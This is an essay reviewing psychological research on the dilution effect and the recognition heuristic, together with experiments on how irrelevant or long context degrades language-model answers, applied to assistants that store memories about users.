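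Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, accept that people compare a person with a stereotype, but argue that Nisbett and colleagues found dilution because their irrelevant details happened to fit the stereotype badly. Details that fit it well should have the opposite effect. For example, owning a games console may be useless for predicting grades but still make a student who hardly studies seem more like a typical failing student. In two experiments, Peters and Rothbart found that irrelevant details could weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they were. A study that uses only badly fitting details will therefore make dilution look more general than it is.

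Averaging needs no stereotype. In the version that Lopes attributes to Shanteau, a judgment is a weighted mean,

judgment = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the value of one piece of information, the weights w add up to 1, and s₀ is a neutral impression that people start with.

Shanteau's bead results fit averaging surprisingly well. The first neutral pair moved the estimate from 19.3 points above 50% to 14.0 points above, so it got about 0.38 times the weight of everything before it. If the second pair got the same weight as the first, the estimate should have fallen to 61.0%, and it fell to 60.6%. But people who moved a fixed fraction of the way toward 50% each time, much as Lopes suggests, would have ended at 60.2%, which is about as close, so the fit doesn't prove that anybody calculates a mean.

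Lopes also describes an experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977). One group rated their total certainty after several samples, as Bayes' rule requires, while another rated their average certainty per sample. When the researchers converted both sets of answers into odds, the second group came closer to the correct odds. One would expect this result if people average whether or not they are asked to.

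Weak supporting evidence can dilute a judgment just as neutral beads can. In an example that Hotaling and colleagues adapt from McKenzie, Lee and Chen, one witness is sure she saw John Smith rob a bank, while a second saw only a man of his height and race. The second account adds a little to the case because it rules out many other people, yet judgments of guilt usually fall after such testimony.

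In an experiment Hotaling and colleagues reported in 2013, 19 students decided which of two families a face belonged to. Each face was a blend of the two families' patriarchs, and the researchers blended the top and bottom halves separately, so one half could resemble a patriarch strongly and the other weakly. Students were less accurate when they saw a strong half with a weak one than when they saw the strong half alone. The loss was larger when the researchers shifted the halves sideways so that they no longer formed a normal face. But students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, which averaging can't explain, because the average of two equal values is the same value. The researchers suggest that people look back and forth between parts of the face until they have seen enough to decide. If so, weak evidence lowers accuracy because people look at it when they would otherwise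 be looking at strong evidence.

Studies also conflict on whether dilution occurs when evidence arrives piece by piece. LaBella and Koehler (2004) used urns, let people revise their judgment after each sample and found no dilution. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, those participants mostly ignored the neutral evidence. Evidence also arrived one draw at a time in Albertazzi and colleagues' own urn experiment, which had a different result, and in Shanteau's bead task. Individual differences might explain some of the conflict. In the urn version of the theft experiment, about two thirds of participants behaved as if white balls meant nothing, and about a fifth behaved like people who reset. A sample with few people in the second group could show no dilution. Judging evidence in sequence therefore does not reliably prevent dilution.

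The remaining explanation is that readers apply the norms of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect each other to mention only what is relevant. When an experimenter describes a student and mentions that he plays tennis, a cooperative reader assumes the tennis matters somehow.

Two experiments removed that assumption. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reports that Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger told some participants the facts had been chosen at random from the person's history, and that dilution then disappeared. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, asked people to judge a product and warned half of them that some of the information might not be relevant. Dilution occurred only in the half who were not warned.

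Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the experimenter as the source of the facts. Participants acted as jurors in a case of fatal assault and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty, before and after reading further evidence. The relevant evidence was that he had repeatedly threatened the victim, and the irrelevant evidence was that he took long strides and liked brightly colored clothes. In one version, witnesses supplied all the evidence. The threats alone raised belief in his guilt from 59% to 66%, but in another group, who also read about his strides and clothes, it fell from 63% to 61%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on conversation.

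Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In a version without witnesses, the two groups' final estimates were almost equal, at 69.9% and 69.2%, and the apparent dilution came from a difference in their starting estimates. In the version with witnesses, the person who described Siem's clothes was unreliable, so participants may have reacted to her rather than to the irrelevance of what she said. A second study varied who said what and asked people how a jury would react. An unreliable witness's trivia reduced the estimate from 72% to 64%. A reliable witness's trivia did not reduce it, but in that case the accusation came from the unreliable witness and had not raised belief, so there was little to dilute. Jurors may well also assume that a court calls witnesses for a reason.

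Madsen and colleagues also quote Kemmelmeier's (2007) objection that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the auditor must allow for a client's possible deception. The urn results of Albertazzi and colleagues are even harder to explain by conversational norms, because participants knew that a white ball was equally likely from either urn, and some of them reset anyway. The assumption of relevance probably accounts for much of the dilution in written descriptions of people, since the dilution vanished in two experiments that removed the assumption. But some dilution remains in tasks where participants have no reason to take a neutral item as a hint.

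### Whether dilution is a mistake

Dilution is plainly an error in tasks with beads and urns. When Albertazzi and colleagues simulated longer investigations using the resets they had observed, the resets made beliefs less accurate, and the simulated judges needed considerably more clues before they were sure enough to act.

Tetlock and Boettger are less certain about descriptions of people. They write that, by statistical standards, it is unreasonable to trust a good predictor less just because irrelevant information accompanies it. But people rarely mention completely irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so a reader has good reason to think the facts in a description matter.

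That defense justifies moving toward the middle only if the trivia reveals something about what the speaker left out. A job reference that praises an applicant's handwriting, for example, counts against the applicant because the writer evidently had nothing better to offer. But if a listener is sure that the tennis matters and can't tell whether it points to good grades or bad, the likelihood ratio is still 1, and the judgment should stay where it was.

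The same reasoning works for the colleague who missed two deadlines. Suppose the user wants to give the strongest case she can, and the chance that she has a third incident to report is 60% if he is unreliable and 20% if he is dependable. She mentions the two deadlines and then talks about his taste in music. The absence of a third incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, so the probability that he is unreliable should fall from 0.80 to 0.67. A listener who makes that adjustment reasons correctly, even though the colleague's taste in music has no bearing on his work.

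This also explains the result for randomly chosen facts. People were right to stop diluting their judgments, because facts picked by chance give no indication of what else there was to tell. Stored memories are more like randomly chosen facts than like a speaker's case against somebody. The forty facts are in the context because the user mentioned them at some point in the past year, so they are no evidence that she has run out of complaints about her colleague.

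Another challenge is that judgments people make without the irrelevant facts can also be biased. Sanborn and colleagues found that participants were overconfident when they saw only the diagnostic evidence. They suggest that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way, and that irrelevant evidence helps by taking the place of what they would have filled in. This explanation best accounted for the results of their five experiments.

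White and Koehler found a different way of filling in missing information. In three experiments with 80, 109 and 61 people, participants judged which strain of flu a patient had, sometimes without knowing whether the patient had a particular symptom. They seemed to replace the unknown symptom with an average value based on the patients they had already seen, which should make judgments milder. People may fill gaps sensibly when they have learned what usually goes there, and otherwise assume the missing information resembles what they already have. If so, judgments about a stranger based on one or two striking facts are the most likely to be too extreme.

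No one can say whether dilution made the predictions about Robert less accurate, because he was fictional. If study time predicts grades only loosely, 3.3 may be a better estimate than 3.6 for a student who studies 31 hours a week. The experiments on people show that irrelevant facts change judgments, but most can't show that the changed judgments are less accurate.

### What the explanations predict for a model with a memory profile

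The explanations make different predictions about an assistant that has the forty facts about its user in its context. The table covers the case where none of the facts is evidence about the question.

| Explanation | Judgment about the colleague | Judgment about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a stereotype | No change, because the facts don't describe him | Less extreme |
| Typicality | No change, for the same reason | Less extreme, more extreme or unchanged, depending on how well the facts fit |
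| Averaging | Less extreme if the facts get any weight | Less extreme, and more so with every added fact |
| Conversation | Less extreme if the facts seem to have been chosen for the question | Less extreme under the same condition |

The two stereotype-based explanations predict "no change" for the colleague only if the model distinguishes him from the user. If the model attributes the user's half marathon to him, the right-hand column applies to him too.

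Of the explanations for dilution, averaging is the most worrying for long memories, because many small weights add up. Suppose a model gives each of the forty facts a tenth of the weight it gives the missed deadlines. Together the facts then have four times the weight of the deadlines, and a judgment of 0.80 falls to 0.56, a dilution index of 0.80. Most experiments on people used far fewer irrelevant facts, so they are weak evidence of what happens with forty. A memory profile also usually reaches the model all at once, like the description of Robert. LaBella and Koehler's finding is about evidence judged in sequence, so it would offer little reassurance here even if it were undisputed.

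The conversational explanation could plausibly apply to language models. They learn from text whose writers mostly mention things for a reason, so they could easily come to treat everything in a prompt as relevant. If so, the way the software introduces a memory should matter. Facts under a heading such as "relevant information about the user" should dilute a judgment more than the same facts with a note that they accompany every conversation. Searching for memories that suit the question would be riskier in this respect than using a fixed profile, because selecting a memory implies that it is relevant. The search might still do less harm overall if it brings in fewer irrelevant facts.

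McHugh and Igou's results suggest looking closely at moral questions. Suppose a user describes something unkind she did and asks whether she was wrong. If a model behaves as people do, the irrelevant facts it remembers about her will soften its verdict. The answer would look like agreement sycophancy (excessive approval or flattery of the user) even if the model had no tendency to please her. Asking about something generous she did would help to separate the two, because dilution should weaken the model's praise while flattery should strengthen it.

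If the finding about accountability also carries over, asking a model to explain its answer could make its judgment worse. An interview made Tetlock and Boettger's students look harder for meaning in the trivia, and their predictions moved almost all the way to the average. A model told to justify its answer using everything it knows about the user might do the same, and its explanation could seem thorough even though the model gave the two missed deadlines hardly any weight.

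## The recognition heuristic and cases where knowing less helps

Dilution experiments add irrelevant facts. Psychologists have also found cases where relevant knowledge makes people less accurate, because never having heard of something can be a clue. A less-is-more effect is any case in which a judge with less information is more accurate than one with more. If such effects were common in judgments about people, an assistant might judge people better with a short memory, even if everything in a longer one were true and relevant.

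### Recognition as a clue

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego, although the Germans knew much less about American cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio.

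Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this strategy the recognition heuristic. A person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it scores higher. Recognizing a city here just means having come across its name before. In the heuristic's original form, nothing else the person knows about the recognized object can change the choice.

The recognition heuristic works for cities because newspapers tend to write more about larger cities, and people are more likely to recognize cities that get more coverage. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles had a correlation of 0.70 with the city's population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. The correlation between recognition and population was lower, at 0.60, and people tended not to recognize large cities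 that got little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund.

In an experiment on how people choose, 22 Chicago students compared pairs of large German cities. When students had heard of only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average.

### When knowing more lowers accuracy

Suppose a test covers every pair among N cities, and a person recognizes n of them. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. In n(N − n) of them the person recognizes exactly one city and is right with probability a, the recognition validity. In n(n − 1)/2 pairs the person recognizes both and is right with probability b, the knowledge validity. In the remaining pairs the person recognizes neither and guesses. There are (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 such pairs, and half the guesses are right. Adding up the expected right answers and dividing by the number of pairs gives

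accuracy = [a × n(N − n) + b × n(n − 1)/2 + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/4] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with three sisters in Paris who take a test on pairs of the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of the cities, the middle sister of half and the eldest of all. When a sister recognizes only one city in a pair, choosing it is right 80% of the time. When she recognizes both, her knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time. The youngest guesses on every pair and gets 50%. The eldest has to rely on her knowledge for every pair and gets 60%. The middle sister can use recognition in just over half the pairs and gets nearly 68%.

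The size of the effect depends heavily on how much more accurate recognition is than knowledge. In the table, a stays at 0.8, while b is either 0.6, as in the sisters' case, or 0.75.

| Cities recognized out of 100 | Accuracy if b = 0.6 | Accuracy if b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.676 | 0.713 |
| 60 | 0.681 | 0.735 |
| 85 | 0.649 | 0.758 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.750 |

When b is 0.6, a person who recognizes 60 cities scores 8 percentage points higher than one who recognizes them all. When b is 0.75, the largest possible advantage from recognizing fewer cities is less than one point.

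The condition for a less-is-more effect is that a is greater than b. If someone who recognizes all N cities forgets one, she relies on recognition instead of knowledge in the 2/N of pairs that include that city. Her accuracy changes by 2(a − b)/N, which is positive when a is greater than b.

This calculation holds a and b fixed, but both can change as a person learns. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore simulated a program that learned German cities in order of fame. Accuracy still peaked before the program recognized every city. When it also learned nine useful facts about each city, accuracy declined very little after the peak.

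The effect is hard to find among real people. Fifty-two Chicago students correctly answered 71.4% of questions about German cities and 71.1% of questions about American ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out that many Americans know their largest cities in order, which raises the score on American cities without any guesswork. Even so, the result is better evidence that ignorance did the students little harm than that it helped them.

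### Whether people rely on recognition alone

People who choose the recognized city 90% of the time may still be using other knowledge. Someone who has heard of Berlin usually also knows that it is the capital, which leads to the same answer. If people relied on recognition alone in half the pairs, and used other knowledge that favored the recognized city in 80% of the rest, they would choose the recognized city in 90% of all pairs.

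Goldstein and Gigerenzer tried to separate the effect of recognition from that of other knowledge by teaching 21 students information that counted against familiar cities. The students learned that German cities with a soccer team in the top league are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs, and that certain well-known cities have no such team. When the students compared those cities with ones they had never heard of, they still chose the familiar city as larger in 273 of 296 cases.

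But the evidence against the familiar city was weak. From what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, so it had only about a 56% chance of being the larger one. If recognition is right 80% of the time, someone who treated recognition and the team information as independent evidence and combined them would still give the familiar city a 76% chance of being larger. The students' choices are therefore as consistent with weighing both pieces of evidence as with using the heuristic.

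Oppenheimer (2003) used stronger evidence in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, pairing invented cities with places near Stanford University that local people knew to be small, such as Sausalito. People chose the real city in only 37% of 81 trials. In a second experiment, the real cities were famous for something other than size, such as Chernobyl and Timbuktu, and people chose them in slightly over 40% of 410 trials. The result was the same when both names seemed to come from one country, which addresses the concern that an invented name like Heingjing may have suggested a big Chinese city.

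Defenders of the heuristic reply that it was never meant for cases in which people already know the answer. This reply fits the Sausalito example better than the Timbuktu one. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, describes a later change to the theory, in which people first assess whether recognition is a sensible guide and only then use it. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same as in Decisions Under Uncertainty* offers some support for this, reporting that people follow recognition more often in tasks where it is more valid. However, Oppenheimer had already objected that a person who has to examine what she knows about each city before applying the heuristic is no longer using a single clue.

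Other researchers disagree about what comes to mind first. Pachur and Hertwig, whom Pohl quotes, hold that recognition is available before people retrieve other knowledge. Pohl thinks people probably retrieve that knowledge almost at once, because they recognize a city as a capital or a tourist site. Newell and Shanks argued in 2004 that people use recognition together with an idea of why they recognize something. In Pohl's example, you recognize a passerby's face but have to remember whether he is a neighbor, an actor or someone you dislike before you know how to greet him.

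When people recognize both names, they could still choose the one that comes to mind faster. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl estimated that people very rarely rely on that speed alone.

Recognition clearly influences people's choices, but the claim that it alone determines them has not held up well. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* points out that the city task, in many variants, has been the favorite experiment in this line of research, and questions whether its results carry over to less orderly situations. Nobody can look up a colleague's reliability the way they can look up a city's population.

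### Why ignoring weak facts can improve a prediction

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a more general reason for leaving information out, one that applies even when everything is familiar. A judge usually has to learn from past cases how much each clue matters. If there are few cases, some of what the judge learns is accidental. Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard division of prediction error:

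total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the judge's average prediction over many possible sets of past cases. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one set to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. Using more clues often lowers bias, but it raises variance because the judge has more weights to estimate.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a degree-4 polynomial, best predicted new observations. The more flexible curves had overfitted, meaning they followed chance ups and downs in the sample. In a second example, they chose the true curve themselves, a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-2 curve, which is too simple to match it, predicted better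 than a degree-10 curve, which could have matched it exactly.

A strategy called take-the-best applies the same idea to clues. It compares two objects on the most predictive clue and looks at the next one only if that clue doesn't separate them. Across 20 data sets, including one on dropout rates at Chicago high schools, it used 2.4 clues on average. Multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates a weight for every clue, used 7.7. Take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately, and regression was better only at matching the cases used to fit it.

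Ignoring information does not always help. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed one environment in which take-the-best did worse than a more demanding version that allowed for overlap between the clues. Which strategy does better can also depend on how many past cases there are to learn from.

The results on small samples apply only loosely to an assistant that reads forty facts about its user, because it has learned about people from an enormous amount of text rather than by fitting weights to a handful of cases. But it still has to estimate what each fact implies about the colleague, and each estimate can be wrong.

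Suppose none of the forty facts is evidence, but the model treats each one as shifting the odds by a factor of 1.1, at random for or against him. Many of the errors cancel, but the odds are still typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A probability that should be 0.80 then usually lands between 0.69 and 0.88. These errors have no consistent direction, so they wouldn't show up in an average over many users, but two users with different hobbies could still get different verdicts on the same colleague.

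By the same reasoning, using a fact helps only if the model's typical error in estimating its weight is smaller than the weight itself. On a logarithmic scale, ignoring the fact causes an error as large as its true weight, while using it causes an error as large as the mistake in the estimate. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is better ignored if the model tends to misjudge that ratio by a factor of 1.2, but a fact with a ratio of 4 is well worth using even with the same error.

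All of this is consistent with the theorem that free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, because the theorem takes the reasoner's own probabilities as given. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* treats strategies like take-the-best as a special case of Bayesian reasoning. On that view, a judge who expects most stored facts to matter very little can give each one a small weight, instead of using it fully or ignoring it, and will still notice the rare fact that matters a lot.

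*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) extends the argument to how long a language model reasons. In a preregistered study of seven models, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions where the models could not tell how good their evidence was, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5 points). Control questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the stronger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The study bears on memory only by analogy, because it varied the amount of reasoning rather than the amount of information, but many judgments about people resemble the questions on which the models got worse.

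### Names and details that displace better evidence

Extra information can also make judgments worse by drawing attention away from more useful information. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the winners of professional basketball games. All participants saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Those who saw the names relied less on these statistics and predicted less accurately, partly because they tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds.

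The names also made basketball fans more confident. In an experiment with real bets, fans earned less money when they knew the names, yet still believed the names helped. This is worse than dilution, which at least makes a judgment more cautious. An assistant affected in the same way would judge the colleague less accurately and sound more confident.

People can lose accuracy this way without learning anything new. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants. People who first predicted details of a game, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win. The researchers ruled out fatigue and inattention, and concluded that thinking about the details led people to give less weight to the information that predicts winners, presumably because less useful information came to mind more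 easily.

Knowledge still helps up to a point. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes research by Kiesler and colleagues (2001), who found that people with moderate knowledge of college basketball were better at predicting it than people who knew less or more.

### Popular names in language models

Language models take a similar shortcut. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for the length of each river. The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own numbers.

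Famous things are often bigger, so a model that chooses the more famous item may know the answer rather than be relying on fame. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which the more popular item, measured by page views, had the higher value exactly half the time. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular item was the correct answer as when it wasn't. At a ratio of 1.25, a model that answered 60% of the first group correctly would answer 48% of the second group correctly.

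The order of the two names had a larger effect than popularity in every model. One small model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct item appeared in the position the model favored. To test whether memory makes an assistant prefer a familiar person, researchers would have to ask each question in both orders, or they could mistake one bias for the other.

Larger models relied more on their own numbers, especially when those numbers were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but in many cases of written reasoning, the model seemed to pick an answer first and then produce figures to justify it.

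The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current assistants are much more capable. The trend with size suggests that popularity affects these assistants less when they can recall the relevant numbers. A question about a colleague has no such number to recall, so a model has less to weigh against a feeling of familiarity, if it has anything like one.

### Familiarity that comes from a user's memory

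Suppose the user asks which of two people should run a project. One is her deskmate, who appears in nine of the assistant's stored notes, and the other works in a different office and appears in none. If the assistant behaved like the people in the city experiments, it would tend to choose the deskmate.

The recognition heuristic works for judging the size of cities because newspapers write more about large ones. An assistant instead hears about people through the user's conversations. She mentions people because they sit near her, need her help or annoy her, which doesn't have much to do with their competence. She may even mention people mostly when something goes wrong, in which case the colleague the assistant has heard more about is more often the less competent one.

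The formula for the three sisters shows how much this would reduce accuracy. Suppose the assistant compares pairs among 100 people, half of whom appear in its memory, and b is 0.6 as before. If familiarity is right only half the time, a judge who always follows it is right in 52% of comparisons, compared with 60% for a judge who knows something about everybody. If familiarity is right 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In both cases a is smaller than b, so the condition for a less-is-more effect isn't met, and learning more about the unfamiliar people would help.

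People rely on familiarity even when it is uninformative. Pohl asked participants which of two Swiss cities is farther from Interlaken, a town near the center of the country. Choosing the recognized city was right exactly half the time. Some participants nearly always chose the city they recognized, while others nearly always chose the one they didn't.

The closest human counterpart to a memory feature is an experiment in which Goldstein and Gigerenzer created the familiarity themselves. Sixteen residents of Munich took four weekly tests on American cities, which repeatedly exposed them to unfamiliar names but taught them nothing else about the cities. By the fourth week, they chose a name from the earlier tests over a completely new one 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The sample was small and the fall only just reached statistical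 significance, but the preference for the repeated names was strong.

An assistant is probably less prone to this, for two reasons. The Munich participants may not have known whether a name was familiar from the news or from last week's test, but the model can see where a stored note came from. A note also usually contains more than a name. If the nine notes about the deskmate describe projects he finished on time, they are evidence, and the model should prefer him for that reason. The risk comes from notes that mention him but have no bearing on his work, such as one about having lunch with him.

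The city experiments did not involve user memory, and the popularity that Lehmann and colleagues studied came from the models' training, not from notes in the context. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that assistants prefer people who appear often in memory.

Memory could make explanations, as well as people, familiar to an assistant. If a user has often talked about her own burnout, the assistant may be quicker to suggest that burnout is why her colleague missed two deadlines. Her burnout is evidence about him only to the extent that they share its cause, such as an overworked team.

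## How irrelevant and long context affects language models

Researchers have tested whether irrelevant text distracts language models by adding it to problems with known answers. Irrelevant text can cause errors in three ways. It may contain a statement that looks usable, such as a mention of a deadline the user missed herself. It may push the relevant text into a position where the model uses it less. It may also cause errors just by making the context longer. A page of forty facts is short, so the main danger is probably statements that look usable. A year of past chats can cause all three problems.

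### Irrelevant statements that look usable

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many altered versions of each of 100 school arithmetic problems by adding one irrelevant sentence. In a problem about how much Maria spends on soap in a year, the added sentence was about her neighbor buying shampoo every 10 months. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, writing out its reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions. It solved every tested version of only 6% of the problems.

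Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was about a different topic and 63.1% when it was about the problem's topic. A sentence about a character's relative or neighbor also lowered accuracy more than one about a stranger. A fact about the user's half marathon should therefore distract a model less than one about her deadlines. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

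Some of the loss may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their methods had solved in the original wording, so almost any change of wording could have lowered the score by a few points. This selection cannot explain the gap of nearly 18 points between sentences on the same topic and those on a different one.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses math problems with irrelevant details that are easier to mistake for relevant ones. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and the much weaker Llama-3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

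| Model | Accuracy without the extra clause | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Critics have disputed the paper's statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that, under the critics' assumptions, the differences between the original problems and reworded ones are not significant. The losses in this table are much larger. GPT-4o lost 32 points, while its score typically varied by 2 to 5 points between sets of problems.

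A better objection is that some of the clauses are not clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, and a cooperative human reader might do the same. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the same conversational effect that contributes to dilution in people.

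*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant context made models choose worse reasoning steps and make more arithmetic mistakes. Models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, even on problems that differed from the training set.

Text that doesn't contain the answer can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, its top answers shifted to Spanish. Similarly, a stored fact could clarify a user's question about a colleague even if it isn't evidence about that colleague.

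### Where the relevant text is

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of how the position of relevant text affects a model's answers. It gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search program picked the other passages for their similarity to the question, much as a memory system picks old chats. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it came last.

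GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 56.1% with no passages and 88.3% with only the right one. When the right passage was tenth of twenty, the model was slightly less accurate than with no passages. Position also mattered in shorter contexts. With ten passages, or roughly 1,500 tokens, accuracy was 76.8% when the right passage came first and 61.2% when it came fifth. Other models varied less. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 56% and 60% wherever the right passage appeared among the twenty.

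*HELMET* (2024) later tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a small model on questions whose evidence could be anywhere in a long text, which removed much of its weakness with facts in the middle. That weakness therefore seems to depend largely on training.

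By mid-2025, the effect of a sentence's position had disappeared from at least one simple task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) hid a sentence at 11 different positions in long documents and found no notable difference in how well models answered a question about it. But position still mattered when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They were more likely to put the different word in the right place if it came early.

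A position effect could easily be mistaken for dilution. If the note about the colleague's missed deadlines is twentieth in a list of forty facts, and the model uses it less there, its verdict will be milder than it should be. The irrelevant facts would have caused this by pushing the note into the middle of the list, without the model giving any weight to their content. Moving the note to the top of the list would show whether position was responsible.

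### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked whether a long context hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They put filler between each problem's evidence and its question. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

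The filler in that test consisted of essays, which could have distracted the model. Replacing them with blank spaces generally reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Du and colleagues then blocked the model from reading the filler at all, so that the only difference from a short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell from 97% to 47%. They link this drop to a bias, acquired in training, toward certain positions.

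The larger commercial models were more robust. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 3 on coding, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on the adding task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on arithmetic and lost no more than 4 on any other task. Du and colleagues did not check whether these models could recite the evidence, so some of the small losses may have come from failing to find it.

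Accuracy improved when the model first copied out the relevant evidence and then answered from that copy, without the long context. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a different test. The method only works if the model copies the right evidence, which is easy to check in an arithmetic problem. It is harder to check when an assistant is judging the user's colleague, because deciding which stored facts count as evidence is already a large part of the judgment.

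Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the models had to find the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate in a text that also contained advice from a college professor. Adding one similar but wrong answer of this kind lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss of accuracy grew with the length of the text. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

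The experiment closest to user memory used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's earlier conversations with an assistant. Chroma gave each model 306 questions twice, once with a chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the shorter input. Letting models reason before they answered improved both scores, but the scores with the full history remained lower.

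The gap is the most that perfect selection could gain, since the short version relied on people who knew which parts held the answer, and a real memory system has to estimate which parts are relevant. Chroma sells software for searching text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but it published its code so others can check the results.

The Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer when near misses were present. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. If this carried over to judgments about people, a long memory would make one assistant vaguer about the colleague and another more likely to misjudge them with confidence.

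### What has improved

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and Chroma's is almost a year and a half old. The best current assistants would probably show smaller losses on the same tasks than the models Chroma tested. The three weaknesses have not shrunk equally.

**Irrelevant statements that look usable** have become much less of a problem when the right answer is clear. On the altered arithmetic problems, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o. By 2026, GPT-5.1 almost never changed its answers after irrelevant updates on the easy problems in the DERELAB benchmark, although such updates could still affect another model's confidence. That effect on confidence matters more for judgments about people than the changed answers do.

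Where a piece of information sits in the context now has little effect on whether a model can find a single sentence, but it still affects whether the model can copy a long sequence exactly. Nobody has shown that position has stopped mattering when a model has to weigh many facts against each other.

Of these weaknesses, trouble with long inputs has the most evidence of persisting in strong models. All 18 models that Chroma tested got worse as the input grew, even though the task stayed the same. This matters for assistants that load long passages from old chats, but much less for a list of forty facts, which is shorter than any of the long inputs in these experiments.

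### How attention could spread too thin

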